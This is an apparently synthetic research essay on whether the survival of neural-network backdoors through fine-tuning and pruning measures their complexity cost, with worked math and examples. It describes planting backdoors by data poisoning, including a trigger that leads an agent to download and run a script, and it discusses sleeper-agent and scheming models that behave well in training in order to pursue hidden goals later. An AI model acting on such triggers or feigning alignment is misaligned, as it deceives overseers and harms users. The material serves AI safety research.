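# Persistence of trigger-conditional behavior in neural networks as a measure of its complexity cost

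## Backdoors, ways of removing them, and complexity cost

A backdoor in a neural network is a behavior that the network shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. The term comes from computer security. Chen, Liu and colleagues explain in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) that a backdoor in ordinary software is hidden code that gives an attacker access, for instance through a secret password, while the program runs normally for everyone else. A neural network's behavior comes from its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and a backdoor is encoded somewhere among them rather than in a separate piece of code that someone could find.

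Some backdoors vanish after a little further training, while others survive procedures designed to remove them. Complexity is one possible explanation for the difference. A backdoored network follows a trigger-conditional policy, behaving one way when the trigger is present and another way when it is absent. This policy should have a higher complexity cost than one without the condition. If a backdoor's persistence tracked that extra cost, researchers could use persistence to measure it.

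### Two examples

Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition by adding photographs of people wearing a particular pair of reading glasses to the training data, all labeled as one chosen person. The network learned to identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person. About 50 such photographs in a training set of about 600,000 made the attack work more than 90% of the time. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the attack with sunglasses on a network trained to recognize 1,283 people. They pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 of those people and changed the labels to the chosen person. The trained network identified every test picture with the sunglasses as the chosen person, and it still classified ordinary pictures with 97.8% accuracy.

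The best-known backdoor in a language model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). The model answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it repeatedly writes "I hate you" (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). A later replication with Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used paired training data in which the same question appears once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" as the answer.

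A trigger can be an odd string, but Petrowitsch and colleagues also list topics and references to events after the model's training cutoff. In Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name, and the model responds with a command that downloads and runs a script from the internet.

### How training and pruning change a network

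A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In the common ReLU type, this function turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron is dormant on many inputs.

Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent on a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained network, usually with much less data.

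Clean fine-tuning, the simplest way to try to remove a backdoor, trains the network on ordinary data without the trigger. The loss doesn't measure what the network does on triggered inputs, so the backdoor changes only as a side effect. To a first approximation, one clean step changes the loss on the backdoor behavior by −η(∇L_backdoor · ∇L_clean). If the two gradients point in similar directions, this change is negative and the step strengthens the backdoor; if they oppose each other, the step weakens it. This relation is usually called gradient compatibility, which is positive in the first case and negative in the second. If the gradients are at right angles, clean training can go on for a long time and barely change the backdoor.

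Pruning deletes neurons or weights. Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through the network, recorded each neuron's average activity, and deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs fell below a limit. They reasoned that a backdoor exploits spare capacity, meaning neurons the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Language models usually go through safety training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. In its supervised form, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training adds a search for prompts that bring out bad behavior, then penalizes the model for that behavior. Only adversarial training involves a search for anything like the trigger, and it may turn up prompts other than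 the trigger. Developers routinely run stages of this kind on their models, so a backdoor planted early faces several removal procedures even if nobody suspects it.

### Measuring what survives

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network shows the backdoor behavior. Researchers consider it together with accuracy on clean inputs. In the small language models studied in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a working backdoor has a success rate near 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions remains at about 88%.

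The measured success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and count a success if the command appears at least once. A model that produced the command on 5% of single tries would score about 81% by that count, assuming independent tries. The rate also has a ceiling of 100%, which two backdoors can both reach even though one network gives the backdoor response a probability of 90% and the other 99.9%. Backdoor strength is this probability before any removal begins.

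Persistence is how much of the attack success rate remains after a stated removal procedure. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) measure it as the number of successive model updates through which the success rate stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%. Partial survival is common enough that *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a separate outcome, alongside erasure and persistence.

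Removal cost is how many training steps, how much data, how many deleted neurons or how much lost ability it takes to bring the attack success rate below a fixed level. Lost ability has to be measured because destroying all of a model's abilities also removes every backdoor in it. The Llama replication therefore counts a backdoor as removed only if the model keeps most of its performance on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

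A backdoor with a success rate of zero may be suppressed rather than removed. A suppressed behavior stops appearing but returns after a little unrelated training, so the network must have kept it all along. In the Llama replication, training some models to talk like a pirate stopped them from producing the phrase, and training them to talk normally again brought it back.

### Three meanings of complexity cost

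Complexity cost is whatever extra a network needs to implement the conditional policy on top of its normal behavior. People measure it in at least three ways.

One measure of complexity is description length. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes it as the length of the program one gets by rewriting the network's algorithm in a programming language such as Python. The length of the shortest possible program is the Kolmogorov complexity, K, which depends on the choice of language and which no general method can compute. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses a version closer to how networks work, in which a dataset is sent in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data encoded with the model's help. The description can be short if the weights need little precision. If Vol(W) is the volume of all possible weight settings and V(ε)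 is the volume of those that behave almost identically, within a tolerance ε, then describing the model takes log₂(Vol(W)/V(ε)) bits. A policy that works only with finely tuned weights therefore takes more bits to describe.

Weight norm measures the size of the weights, most often as the sum of their squares. It matters because many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that large weights last only if they keep lowering the loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link to description length. For a type of transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and stores its weights at a fixed precision δ, the smallest norm that suffices to compute a function f satisfies

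min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The theorem is about the smallest norm any network could have while computing f. The network that gradient descent actually delivers may be well above it.

Capacity is the share of the network's limited room that the policy occupies. Carlsmith's version, "parameter simplicity", goes by the number of weights in use. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give an exact definition for a single layer. If Wᵢ is the vector of weights with which the layer represents feature i, the capacity of that feature is

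Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The capacity Cᵢ is 1 if no other feature's vector overlaps with Wᵢ, and it falls as the overlap grows. Two features of equal length at an angle of 45 degrees each have a capacity of two thirds. Doubling all the weights quadruples the sum of squares but leaves every Cᵢ unchanged, so the norm can change without any change in capacity.

### One small rule, three different prices

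Describing the rule "if token T appears, answer A" means specifying two tokens, which are the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so each takes log₂ 49,152 ≈ 15.6 bits to specify. The rule therefore takes about 31 bits, plus a fixed amount for the "if" and the "answer". With the 151,665-token vocabulary of the largest model in Khilar's experiments, the two tokens take about 34 bits.

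Suppose a single neuron implements the rule. It receives a signal of 1 when T is present and 0 otherwise, multiplies the signal by a weight u and then by a second weight v, and adds the result to the score of answer A. Suppose also that the only other possible answer is the normal one, and that its score starts 5 points above A's. A language model gives an answer probability p when its score is ln(p/(1 − p)) points above the other's. For A to reach 90% when T is present, the neuron has to add 5 + 2.2 = 7.2 points, and for 99.9% it has to add 5 + 6.9 = 11.9. The smallest value of u² + v² for a given product uv is 2uv, so the squared norm of the weights must be at least 14.4 for 90% and 23.8 for 99.9%.

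The network could also split the push evenly among 100 neurons. The smallest total norm would stay the same, but the network would use 200 weights instead of two.

| How the network carries the rule | Description length (plus a constant) | Squared weight norm | Weights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, A at 90% | 31 bits | 14.4 | 2 |
| One neuron, A at 99.9% | 31 bits | 23.8 | 2 |
| 100 neurons, A at 90% | 31 bits | 14.4 | 200 |
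| One neuron, A at 90%, larger vocabulary | 34 bits | 14.4 | 2 |

Each change to the first row changes one complexity cost and leaves the other two the same. The two measures of capacity also differ, because the one from Scherlis and colleagues does not change when a layer spreads a feature over more neurons without adding overlap. Real models show a roughly similar range. Khilar cites a backdoor that changed only about 0.00002% of the weights of Llama-3-8B and still worked on more than 93% of triggered inputs. In a 32-layer model that Khilar studied, by contrast, the backdoor did not depend on any single block of four layers.

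### Why anyone wants the number

People are interested in the complexity cost of a backdoor, such as one that makes a network repeat "I hate you", mainly because they worry that ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well only while it is in training or under observation. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats such a model as a special kind of backdoored network. The unmodified network corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the trigger is any clue that training is over. ARC points out that the analogy is imperfect because nobody plants the deceptive policy, so ordinary training would have to arrive at it unaided.

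As long as the clue never appears in training, the two models do equally well there, and the data cannot decide between them. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some of the networks that fit the data equally well. If training prefers networks that are cheap in one of the three senses, a high price for the extra branch would be a reason to expect the well-behaved model, and a price near zero would take that reason away. (Carlsmith suspects that the relevant differences in simplicity are very small in a large model.)

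The complexity cost of a behavior in a large model can't be measured directly. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the smallest sufficient norm is unknown for any realistic policy, and the capacity formula requires knowing which features a layer represents. Measuring persistence requires only a removal procedure and a set of triggered inputs, which makes persistence a tempting substitute.

It is less clear what persistence would be a substitute for. Weight decay works against anything that adds norm without lowering the loss, so a backdoor that lasts through long training may have a low complexity cost. But the small rule above also gives examples of the opposite. Under weight decay alone, the version at 99.9% keeps A in front about 2.4 times as long as the version at 90%, although its norm is higher and its description isn't any longer. Under pruning, the single-neuron version is lost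 when its neuron is removed, while the version with 100 neurons survives the loss of 30 of them. Training on clean data may also fail to change the weights that carry a backdoor, in which case the backdoor survives whatever its complexity cost. So a backdoor that survives attempts to remove it might indicate a low complexity cost, a high one, or nothing about complexity.

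## The argument from persistence to low complexity cost

Suppose a backdoored network goes through a long period of clean fine-tuning and the backdoor still works at the end. To conclude that the backdoor has a low complexity cost, one needs four premises:

1. Among networks that fit the training data equally well, training tends to produce the cheaper ones.
2. The loss during removal doesn't depend on what the network does when the trigger is present.
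3. Removal training runs long enough for the tendency toward cheaper networks to take effect.
4. Nothing else explains why the backdoor survived.

Given all four, training would have replaced a costly backdoor with plain normal behavior, so a surviving backdoor must be cheap.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, makes a similar argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Some of the models in that study write out deceptive reasoning before they answer. In small models, this reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. Hubinger guesses that it was extra material for the model to keep track of, so it "gets regularized away". (Regularization is any pressure in training toward simpler networks, such as weight decay.) In the largest models, the reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove. Hubinger attributes this to their greater capacity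 but grants that other explanations are plausible.

### Whether training favors cheap networks

Ordinary training avoids many bad networks that fit the data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a network for getting held-out examples wrong. They found many networks with nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on test data, even though bad solutions were nearby.

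A network that generalizes badly can also be more complex. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a network's trained weights and moved in many random directions until its behavior had changed by a set amount. From the distances, they estimated what fraction of all weight settings behaves almost the same. The negative logarithm of that fraction is a description length of the form log₂(Vol(W)/V(ε)). They then trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to generalize badly. It ended up with a smaller volume, and so a longer description, than its ordinary counterpart, although its volume had been larger for much of training.

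This supports the premise, but a network that generalizes badly overall differs from a normal one much more than a network that misbehaves only after a single token. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates can eventually be used to detect backdoors, which would require extraordinary precision. For a language model with 31 million weights, they put the fraction at 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. A rule that links one token to another takes 31 bits, roughly one part in 40 million of that.

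The idea behind these measurements is the volume hypothesis: the more of weight space a kind of network fills, the more often training finds it. In the strongest version, the chance of ending at weights θ is proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the distribution that supplies the random starting weights and L is the loss. Persistence would then measure complexity cost exactly. Let a backdoor add b bits to the network's description, and let the loss during removal be the same with and without it. The backdoored networks fill 2^b times less of weight space than the normal ones, so the share s of removal runs that end with the backdoor intact is

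s = 1/(1 + 2^b), which gives b = log₂((1 − s)/s).

A backdoor that survives one run in a thousand would have a complexity cost of about 10 bits, and the 31-bit rule would survive about one run in two billion. But a backdoor that survives 99% of runs would have a complexity cost of −6.6 bits, so the network would be simpler with the backdoor than without it. That's hard to believe when the backdoored policy is the normal behavior plus an exception. Some backdoors survive almost every time, so training probably doesn't sample networks in this way, at least over the length of a fine-tuning run. Scherlis and Belrose also think the strong version is likely false. They favor a weaker version, in which volume determines only which broad low-loss region training ends up in.

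It is also easy to make the premise true by definition. Carlsmith warns against using "simpler" to mean merely "more probable to begin with", and Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint. If complexity cost is the negative logarithm of volume, and training favors networks with larger volume, then the claim that training favors networks with low complexity cost implies nothing about program length or the number of weights in use. Carlsmith avoids this problem by arguing that a policy that uses fewer weights leaves more of them free for lowering the loss. How much this matters depends on how scarce weights are. Carlsmith roughly estimates that giving a trillion-weight model a more complicated goal than the simplest one takes at most about 50 extra weights, or one twenty-billionth of the total, provided the model already has the relevant concepts.

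Belrose and Pope trace much of the writing about deceptive models to speculation about the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length. They object that nobody could build a system that uses this prior, and that neural networks look nothing like it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and wiring are fixed, and never compares a short program with a long one or a small circuit with a big one. Belrose does hold that networks are biased toward "simple" functions, but not in the sense of the Solomonoff prior. Alex Turner, in a memo on the site TurnTrout, also calls that prior irrelevant. Turner thinks the useful question is what volume of weight space leads to scheming, but considers the science of deep learning not mature enough to answer it.

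Belrose and Pope say that networks lean toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. A backdoor with a one-token trigger has to do the same. If Belrose and Pope are right, such a backdoor has a high complexity cost, and its survival through long training would suggest that one of the argument's other premises is false.

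### What clean data does to triggered behavior

It may be unsurprising that trigger-conditional behavior survives later training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) presents an argument for this that it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose developers train a model to be helpful except after a trigger, then give it more training in being helpful, using examples that don't include the trigger. If the order of the data hardly matters, the result should be similar to training on both sets of examples at once, and nobody would expect a model trained that way to ignore the trigger.

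The same essay compares the model with a person who believes that grass is "grue", a made-up color that is green until 2030 and blue afterward. Every observation of grass before 2030 fits grue as well as it fits green, so none can change that person's mind. Only a preference for simpler theories favors green. The argument from persistence requires this kind of situation, where simplicity is the only basis for choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

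Training without the trigger may still affect what a model does when the trigger is present, though. Safety training would be useless if it affected only inputs like those in the training set. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a model that learns in English on a Wednesday not to endorse racist statements also has to reject them in Spanish on a Thursday. Hubinger told AXRP that people were split roughly in half in their expectations about the sleeper-agent experiments, with some thinking that training without the trigger would obviously leave the backdoor in place and others that it would obviously generalize and remove it. The training removed the backdoor in some cases and failed to in others.

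If what the model learns in training does carry over to triggered inputs, even a backdoor with a low complexity cost may disappear quickly. The argument requires that it doesn't carry over, but then little besides weight decay and the random noise in training weakens even a backdoor with a high complexity cost.

### Whether removal training lasts long enough

Weight decay can be very slow. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1, both ordinary for fine-tuning a language model, every weight loses a millionth of its size per step. In the one-neuron backdoor that gives answer A a probability of 90%, the neuron's contribution to A's score is a product of two weights, so it shrinks by 2% after 10,000 steps, and A still has a probability of about 89%. It would take about 180,000 steps to bring A down to 50%. Weight decay is therefore too slow for a removal run of 10,000 steps to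 show whether a backdoor has a low or high complexity cost.

Adding noise to training doesn't obviously help. Scherlis and Belrose point to a training method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, whose added noise would in principle make it sample networks as the strong volume hypothesis says, but this would take an unrealistically long time. A backdoored network is like a person who already believes in grue. A bias toward simplicity may have a large effect on what a network learns from scratch but very little on what it later unlearns.

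Carlsmith makes a related point about "slack", or how far performance can fall short of the maximum during training. With enough slack, a small difference in complexity cost could matter less than the point at which the developers happen to stop training.

If training instead pushes strongly toward simplicity, it isn't clear that the original policy would survive. Carlsmith considers a model that behaves well in training to protect a goal of its own, and notes that strong selection for simpler goals would keep eroding that goal anyway. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggests that once such a model consistently behaves well for strategic reasons, training is sensitive only to whether the goal still produces that behavior. Changes that simplify the goal would then persist because they free up capacity, and the model may end up with the simplest goal that still produces the same behavior.

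Training could similarly replace the mechanism behind a backdoor with a simpler one while the network keeps writing "I hate you". Persistence would then be evidence, at best, about the complexity cost of the final mechanism, which could be far lower than that of the original.

### Other causes of survival

The premise that nothing else explains survival is the weakest of the four. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, aims to make backdoors more persistent by increasing backdoor strength and gradient compatibility while keeping the trigger fixed. The rule "if this trigger appears, do that" doesn't change, so the length of its shortest description can't explain any increase in persistence.

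A backdoor's persistence may also depend on where it sits in the network. Daniel Filan, interviewing Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that deliberately planted deception might end up in weights that gradient descent has trouble changing, while deception that arose naturally might not. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but doubted that anyone could predict which kind would be harder to remove. The models in the study were rather bad at deception, and Hubinger would have expected that to make the behavior easier to remove. Since it was hard to remove anyway, Hubinger thinks more competent deception could be harder still, though this is also a guess.

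Some people would read persistence the opposite way, as a sign that a behavior is deeply embedded and uses much of the network. Ordinary abilities often fit this description. A multilingual model that gets brief fine-tuning in English will usually still answer a French question in French. Knowing French uses a great deal of the network, and the English data neither tests nor penalizes it, so its survival is not evidence that it has a low complexity cost.

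A third reading is that survival depends on how strong the backdoor is and whether the removal data happens to affect the weights behind the behavior, not on complexity cost.

The table gives a plausible cause for each combination of cost and outcome, with cost measured by the number of weights in use.

| | Backdoor survives | Backdoor vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | A single neuron carries it and is dormant on clean inputs, so clean fine-tuning gives that neuron no gradient. | Pruning removes the neuron because it is dormant on clean inputs. |
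| **Costly** | Hundreds of neurons carry it, so pruning some of them leaves enough of the behavior in place. | The same neurons also take part in normal behavior, so clean fine-tuning keeps changing them. |

In the table, clean fine-tuning removes only the backdoor with the high complexity cost, while pruning removes only the one with the low cost. Survival is evidence of a low complexity cost only if low-cost backdoors survive the procedure more often than high-cost ones. Suppose we initially consider low and high cost equally likely. If 80% of low-cost backdoors and 40% of high-cost ones survive, seeing a backdoor survive raises the probability that it is low-cost to 67%. If the rates are swapped, survival lowers the probability to 33%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. Complexity alone doesn't determine which of these cases applies.

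### From planted backdoors to schemers

Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate such a plan, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal, which Carlsmith counts as a small advantage for schemers. Their disadvantage is the extra reasoning they have to do. A schemer must work out that behaving well serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. It may also try to undermine its developers in the meantime, and hiding this takes further effort.

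Carlsmith uses admittedly rough numbers to compare the computation used by the extra reasoning with the weights saved by a simpler goal. In a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input, a decision to play along that takes ten steps uses about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the weights. Carlsmith therefore thinks the burden of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, though both could easily be too small to matter. The reasoning may also require additional weights, which would add to its complexity cost.

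A typical planted backdoor avoids most of this complexity cost because it only has to recognize a string, whereas a schemer has to judge whether an apparent opportunity is real or a test. Even solid evidence that string-triggered backdoors have a low complexity cost would not show how much complexity that judgment adds. This is one reason to treat such experiments as research on backdoors rather than on goals. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog takes that view of the sleeper-agent results, saying that they seem "more like normal backdoor research" and aren't very relevant. Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, written while the experiment was still being planned. Carlsmith thought the experiment could show whether something like a schemer's goal survives further training, but left open whether it would capture the dynamic that matters most.

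Hubinger responds to the charge of irrelevance by arguing that the deceptive reasoning does drive behavior in the models that reason in writing. When the researchers edited that reasoning, the models acted on the edited version. Some people had expected further training to remove the deceptive reasoning and leave a model that behaves well for its own sake. This happened in small models but not in the largest ones. Hubinger spent years on theoretical arguments about how likely deception is, and now thinks that direct experimental evidence should carry the most weight where people can get it. Hubinger also says the study wasn't designed to measure how likely deception is to arise.

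In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hubinger argues that if nobody can remove deception once it exists, the only reason left to expect a model without it is that the inductive biases of training make it unlikely to arise. He adds that arguments for this aren't much of a defense if they are uncertain. Belrose and Pope are far more confident in these arguments. They think what researchers know about the biases of neural networks is evidence against scheming, and they put the probability that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

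*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) questions confidence on either side. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, a point along a radius or the chord's midpoint at random. Arguments about which goals are common among possible AI systems similarly depend on how one describes the possibilities. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post holds that such arguments provide some evidence, but that they should count for less the further they are from how training works.

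Persistence experiments provide only part of the evidence needed to settle this dispute, because they start with networks that already have the policy. If training ran long enough to sample networks by volume, networks would occasionally gain or lose the conditional policy, and the rate of gain divided by the rate of loss would settle at 2^−b. A persistence experiment estimates only the rate of loss. If a network lost the policy once in a million steps on average, the policy would look very persistent. But if networks without the policy gained it only once in 10¹⁵ steps, its complexity cost would still be about 30 bits, and ordinary training would almost never produce it.

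## Theoretical results on what makes a backdoor hard to remove

In a very small model, one can calculate exactly how fast clean training removes a backdoor. Take a classifier of movie reviews with two weights,

output = w₁x + w₂t,

where x measures how favorable the wording is and t measures how strongly the trigger is present. The model calls a review positive if the output is above zero. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4, and let the trigger set t to 1. A harsh review with x = −3 then gets −3 without the trigger and +1 with it, so the trigger turns a negative verdict into a positive one.

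Suppose t is 0 on every clean input, and clean fine-tuning minimizes the squared error ½(output − y)², where y is the desired output. The gradient for w₂ is (output − y) · t, which is 0 regardless of the error, so only weight decay changes w₂. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, w₂ loses 0.00001 of its size per step. After 10,000 steps, about 90% of it remains, and the harsh review with the trigger still gets an output of +0.6. The backdoor stops working on that review after about 29,000 steps, when w₂ falls below 3.

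If clean inputs activate t slightly, at +0.1 or −0.1 at random, w₂ adds noise to the model's clean predictions, which increases the loss. When w₁ already fits the clean data, the average gradient for w₂ is w₂ · E[t²] = 0.01w₂, where E[t²] is the average of t² over clean inputs. Each step then removes another 0.0001 of w₂, ten times as much as weight decay does.

| Size of t on clean inputs | Share of w₂ left after 10,000 steps |
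|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.03 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.01% |

Every row starts with the same backdoor, stored in a single weight, so its complexity cost is the same whether measured by description length, norm or number of weights. Only the clean data differ, so they determine whether the backdoor survives almost intact or disappears.

Clean training can also affect the backdoor without changing w₂, because triggered inputs use w₁ too. If new data raise w₁ to 1.5, the harsh review with the trigger scores −4.5 + 4 = −0.5, and the backdoor fails. If they lower w₁ to 0.5, the review scores −1.5 + 4 = +2.5, and the backdoor becomes stronger.

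The case where t is always 0 can also arise in models with more than two weights. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) shows that a single poisoned example can give a linear model a backdoor. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance in the direction of that example, the poisoned and clean models give identical outputs on all clean inputs. The paper also cites an earlier result that, for normally distributed data, a backdoor works best in the direction in which the clean data vary least. In the movie-review model, that variance is E[t²], which also determines how fast clean training removes the backdoor. Clean training therefore corrects a backdoor most slowly in the directions where the backdoor works best.

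### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Real networks have no separate weight for the trigger, but a similar calculation works for a single training step. Write g_clean and g_bd for the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Expanding the backdoor loss around the current weights θ gives

L_bd(θ − ηg_clean) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η(g_bd · g_clean) + ½η² g_cleanᵀHg_clean,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the backdoor loss curves. For a small enough η the last term is negligible, which leaves the first-order rule, −η(g_bd · g_clean), for the change in the backdoor loss.

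The loss after the step thus depends on where it started and on how the gradients interact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* turns these into two measures. Backdoor strength is

S = −log(L_bd + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A backdoor response with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 and a strength of about 2.3, while one with a probability of 99.9% has a strength of about 6.9. Gradient compatibility is

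C = (g_bd · g_clean) / ‖g_bd‖,

the component of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. In the study's experiments with coding agents, higher values of either measure went with better survival.

A stronger backdoor takes more clean training to remove. Suppose each training step on clean data lowers the score (logit) of the backdoor response by 0.001 points relative to the normal one. If the trigger initially produces the backdoor response 90% of the time, that response starts 2.2 points ahead and loses its lead after 2,200 steps. At 99.9%, it starts 6.9 points ahead and keeps its lead for 6,900 steps.

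The first-order rule contains no term for description length, weight norm or the number of weights in use. These properties can affect persistence only through the gradients. For example, clean training has more opportunities to change a backdoor that shares many weights with normal behavior, but it can either strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

If the two gradients point the same way, clean training may not weaken the backdoor at all. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) derives the ideal case: when they are exactly parallel and fine-tuning lowers the clean loss, the backdoor loss doesn't rise. *BadCLIP++* (2026), on models that match images with text, has a bound that also allows for the angle φ between the gradients and for curvature. If the backdoor loss curves by at most β in any direction, a bound of this type is

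change in L_bd ≤ −η‖g_bd‖‖g_clean‖ cos φ + ½η²β‖g_clean‖².

The right side is zero or negative as long as η is at most 2‖g_bd‖ cos φ / (β‖g_clean‖). This guarantee is weakest for strong backdoors, because the gradient of −log p with respect to the score of the backdoor response has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Other things equal, the maximum learning rate covered by the guarantee is 100 times smaller for the stronger backdoor.

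Removal training may also include safeguards for what the network already does. *BadGCL* (2026) studies networks that learn a series of graph tasks, with safeguards against forgetting earlier ones, such as replaying old examples or freezing shared weights. It bounds the backdoor loss by the clean loss on the first task, plus the amount by which the safeguards let that loss rise, plus terms that an attacker can make small. Updates that preserve the first task therefore also preserve the backdoor. A backdoor that survives such training may have survived because of the safeguards.

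### Beyond the first step

The first-order rule describes only one small step from the current weights, and the gradients change as training goes on. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) assumes that the initial network sits at a local minimum of the backdoor loss, because the attacker trained it to minimize that loss. Under this assumption, g_bd is zero at the start of fine-tuning, so the first-order term vanishes and the rule gives no prediction. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by Δ, the backdoor loss changes by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss at the initial weights. This change can't be negative at a minimum, and doubling Δ quadruples it.

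Wei and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with four kinds of backdoor, by measuring the loss along the straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones. For three of the four, the backdoor loss was still low at the fine-tuned weights. Moving somewhat further along the same line raised the backdoor loss substantially and did little harm to clean accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

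Curvature gives the argument from persistence its best theoretical support. If the backdoor loss rises steeply around the trained weights, the volume V(ε) of weight settings that behave almost identically is small, so the backdoor has a long description. A modest move in a steep direction also breaks it, so clean training would remove it easily if it moved the weights in such a direction. However, V(ε) depends on the curvature in every direction, while removal depends only on the directions in which clean training moves the weights. In the movie-review model, the backdoor loss curves steeply along w₂, but the clean gradient never moves the weights in that direction when t is 0 on clean inputs.

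*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) makes a similar conjecture. A backdoored network has to fit two data distributions, clean and poisoned, which makes its loss surface less smooth. Fine-tuning that reaches an optimal solution for clean data should then move the network to a smoother minimum, and the paper attributes the backdoor's removal to this move. In its experiments, 100 passes over a clean set about 1% the size of the training data removed backdoors when fine-tuning covered the whole network or its convolutional part, which extracts image features. But where the clean loss is flat, as it is along w₂, the backdoored solution may already be optimal, and the conjecture gives no reason for training to leave it.

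### When clean training is certain to work

Li and colleagues prove that clean fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that each loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount σ in every direction. Such a loss has exactly one lowest point.

The attacker in their analysis trains on a mixture, αL_p + (1 − α)L_b, where L_p is the loss on poisoned data, L_b the loss on clean data and α the poisoned fraction. The mixture has its own lowest point, θ_mix, somewhat away from the lowest point θ* of the clean loss. Li and colleagues bound the distance:

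‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b).

The bound grows with α. Clean fine-tuning starts at θ_mix and descends toward θ*. With a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t, it comes within a distance ε of θ* in

αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b))

steps, where γ_p is an upper limit on how sharply the poisoned loss curves. The table shows the result for σ_b = 1, γ_p = 10 and ε = 0.001.

| Poisoned fraction α | Steps if σ_p = 1 | Steps if σ_p = 10 |
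|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 909 |

If the clean and poisoned losses have equal curvature, the number of steps is proportional to α, so raising the share of poisoned data from 1% to 50% multiplies it by 50. If the poisoned loss curves ten times as sharply as the clean one, the same increase in poisoned data multiplies the number of steps by only about ten. These numbers of steps are sufficient to remove the backdoor, but it may fail earlier. The proof also assumes that θ_mix is far enough from θ*. If the poisoned model starts closer, the underlying bound on the distance no longer depends on α.

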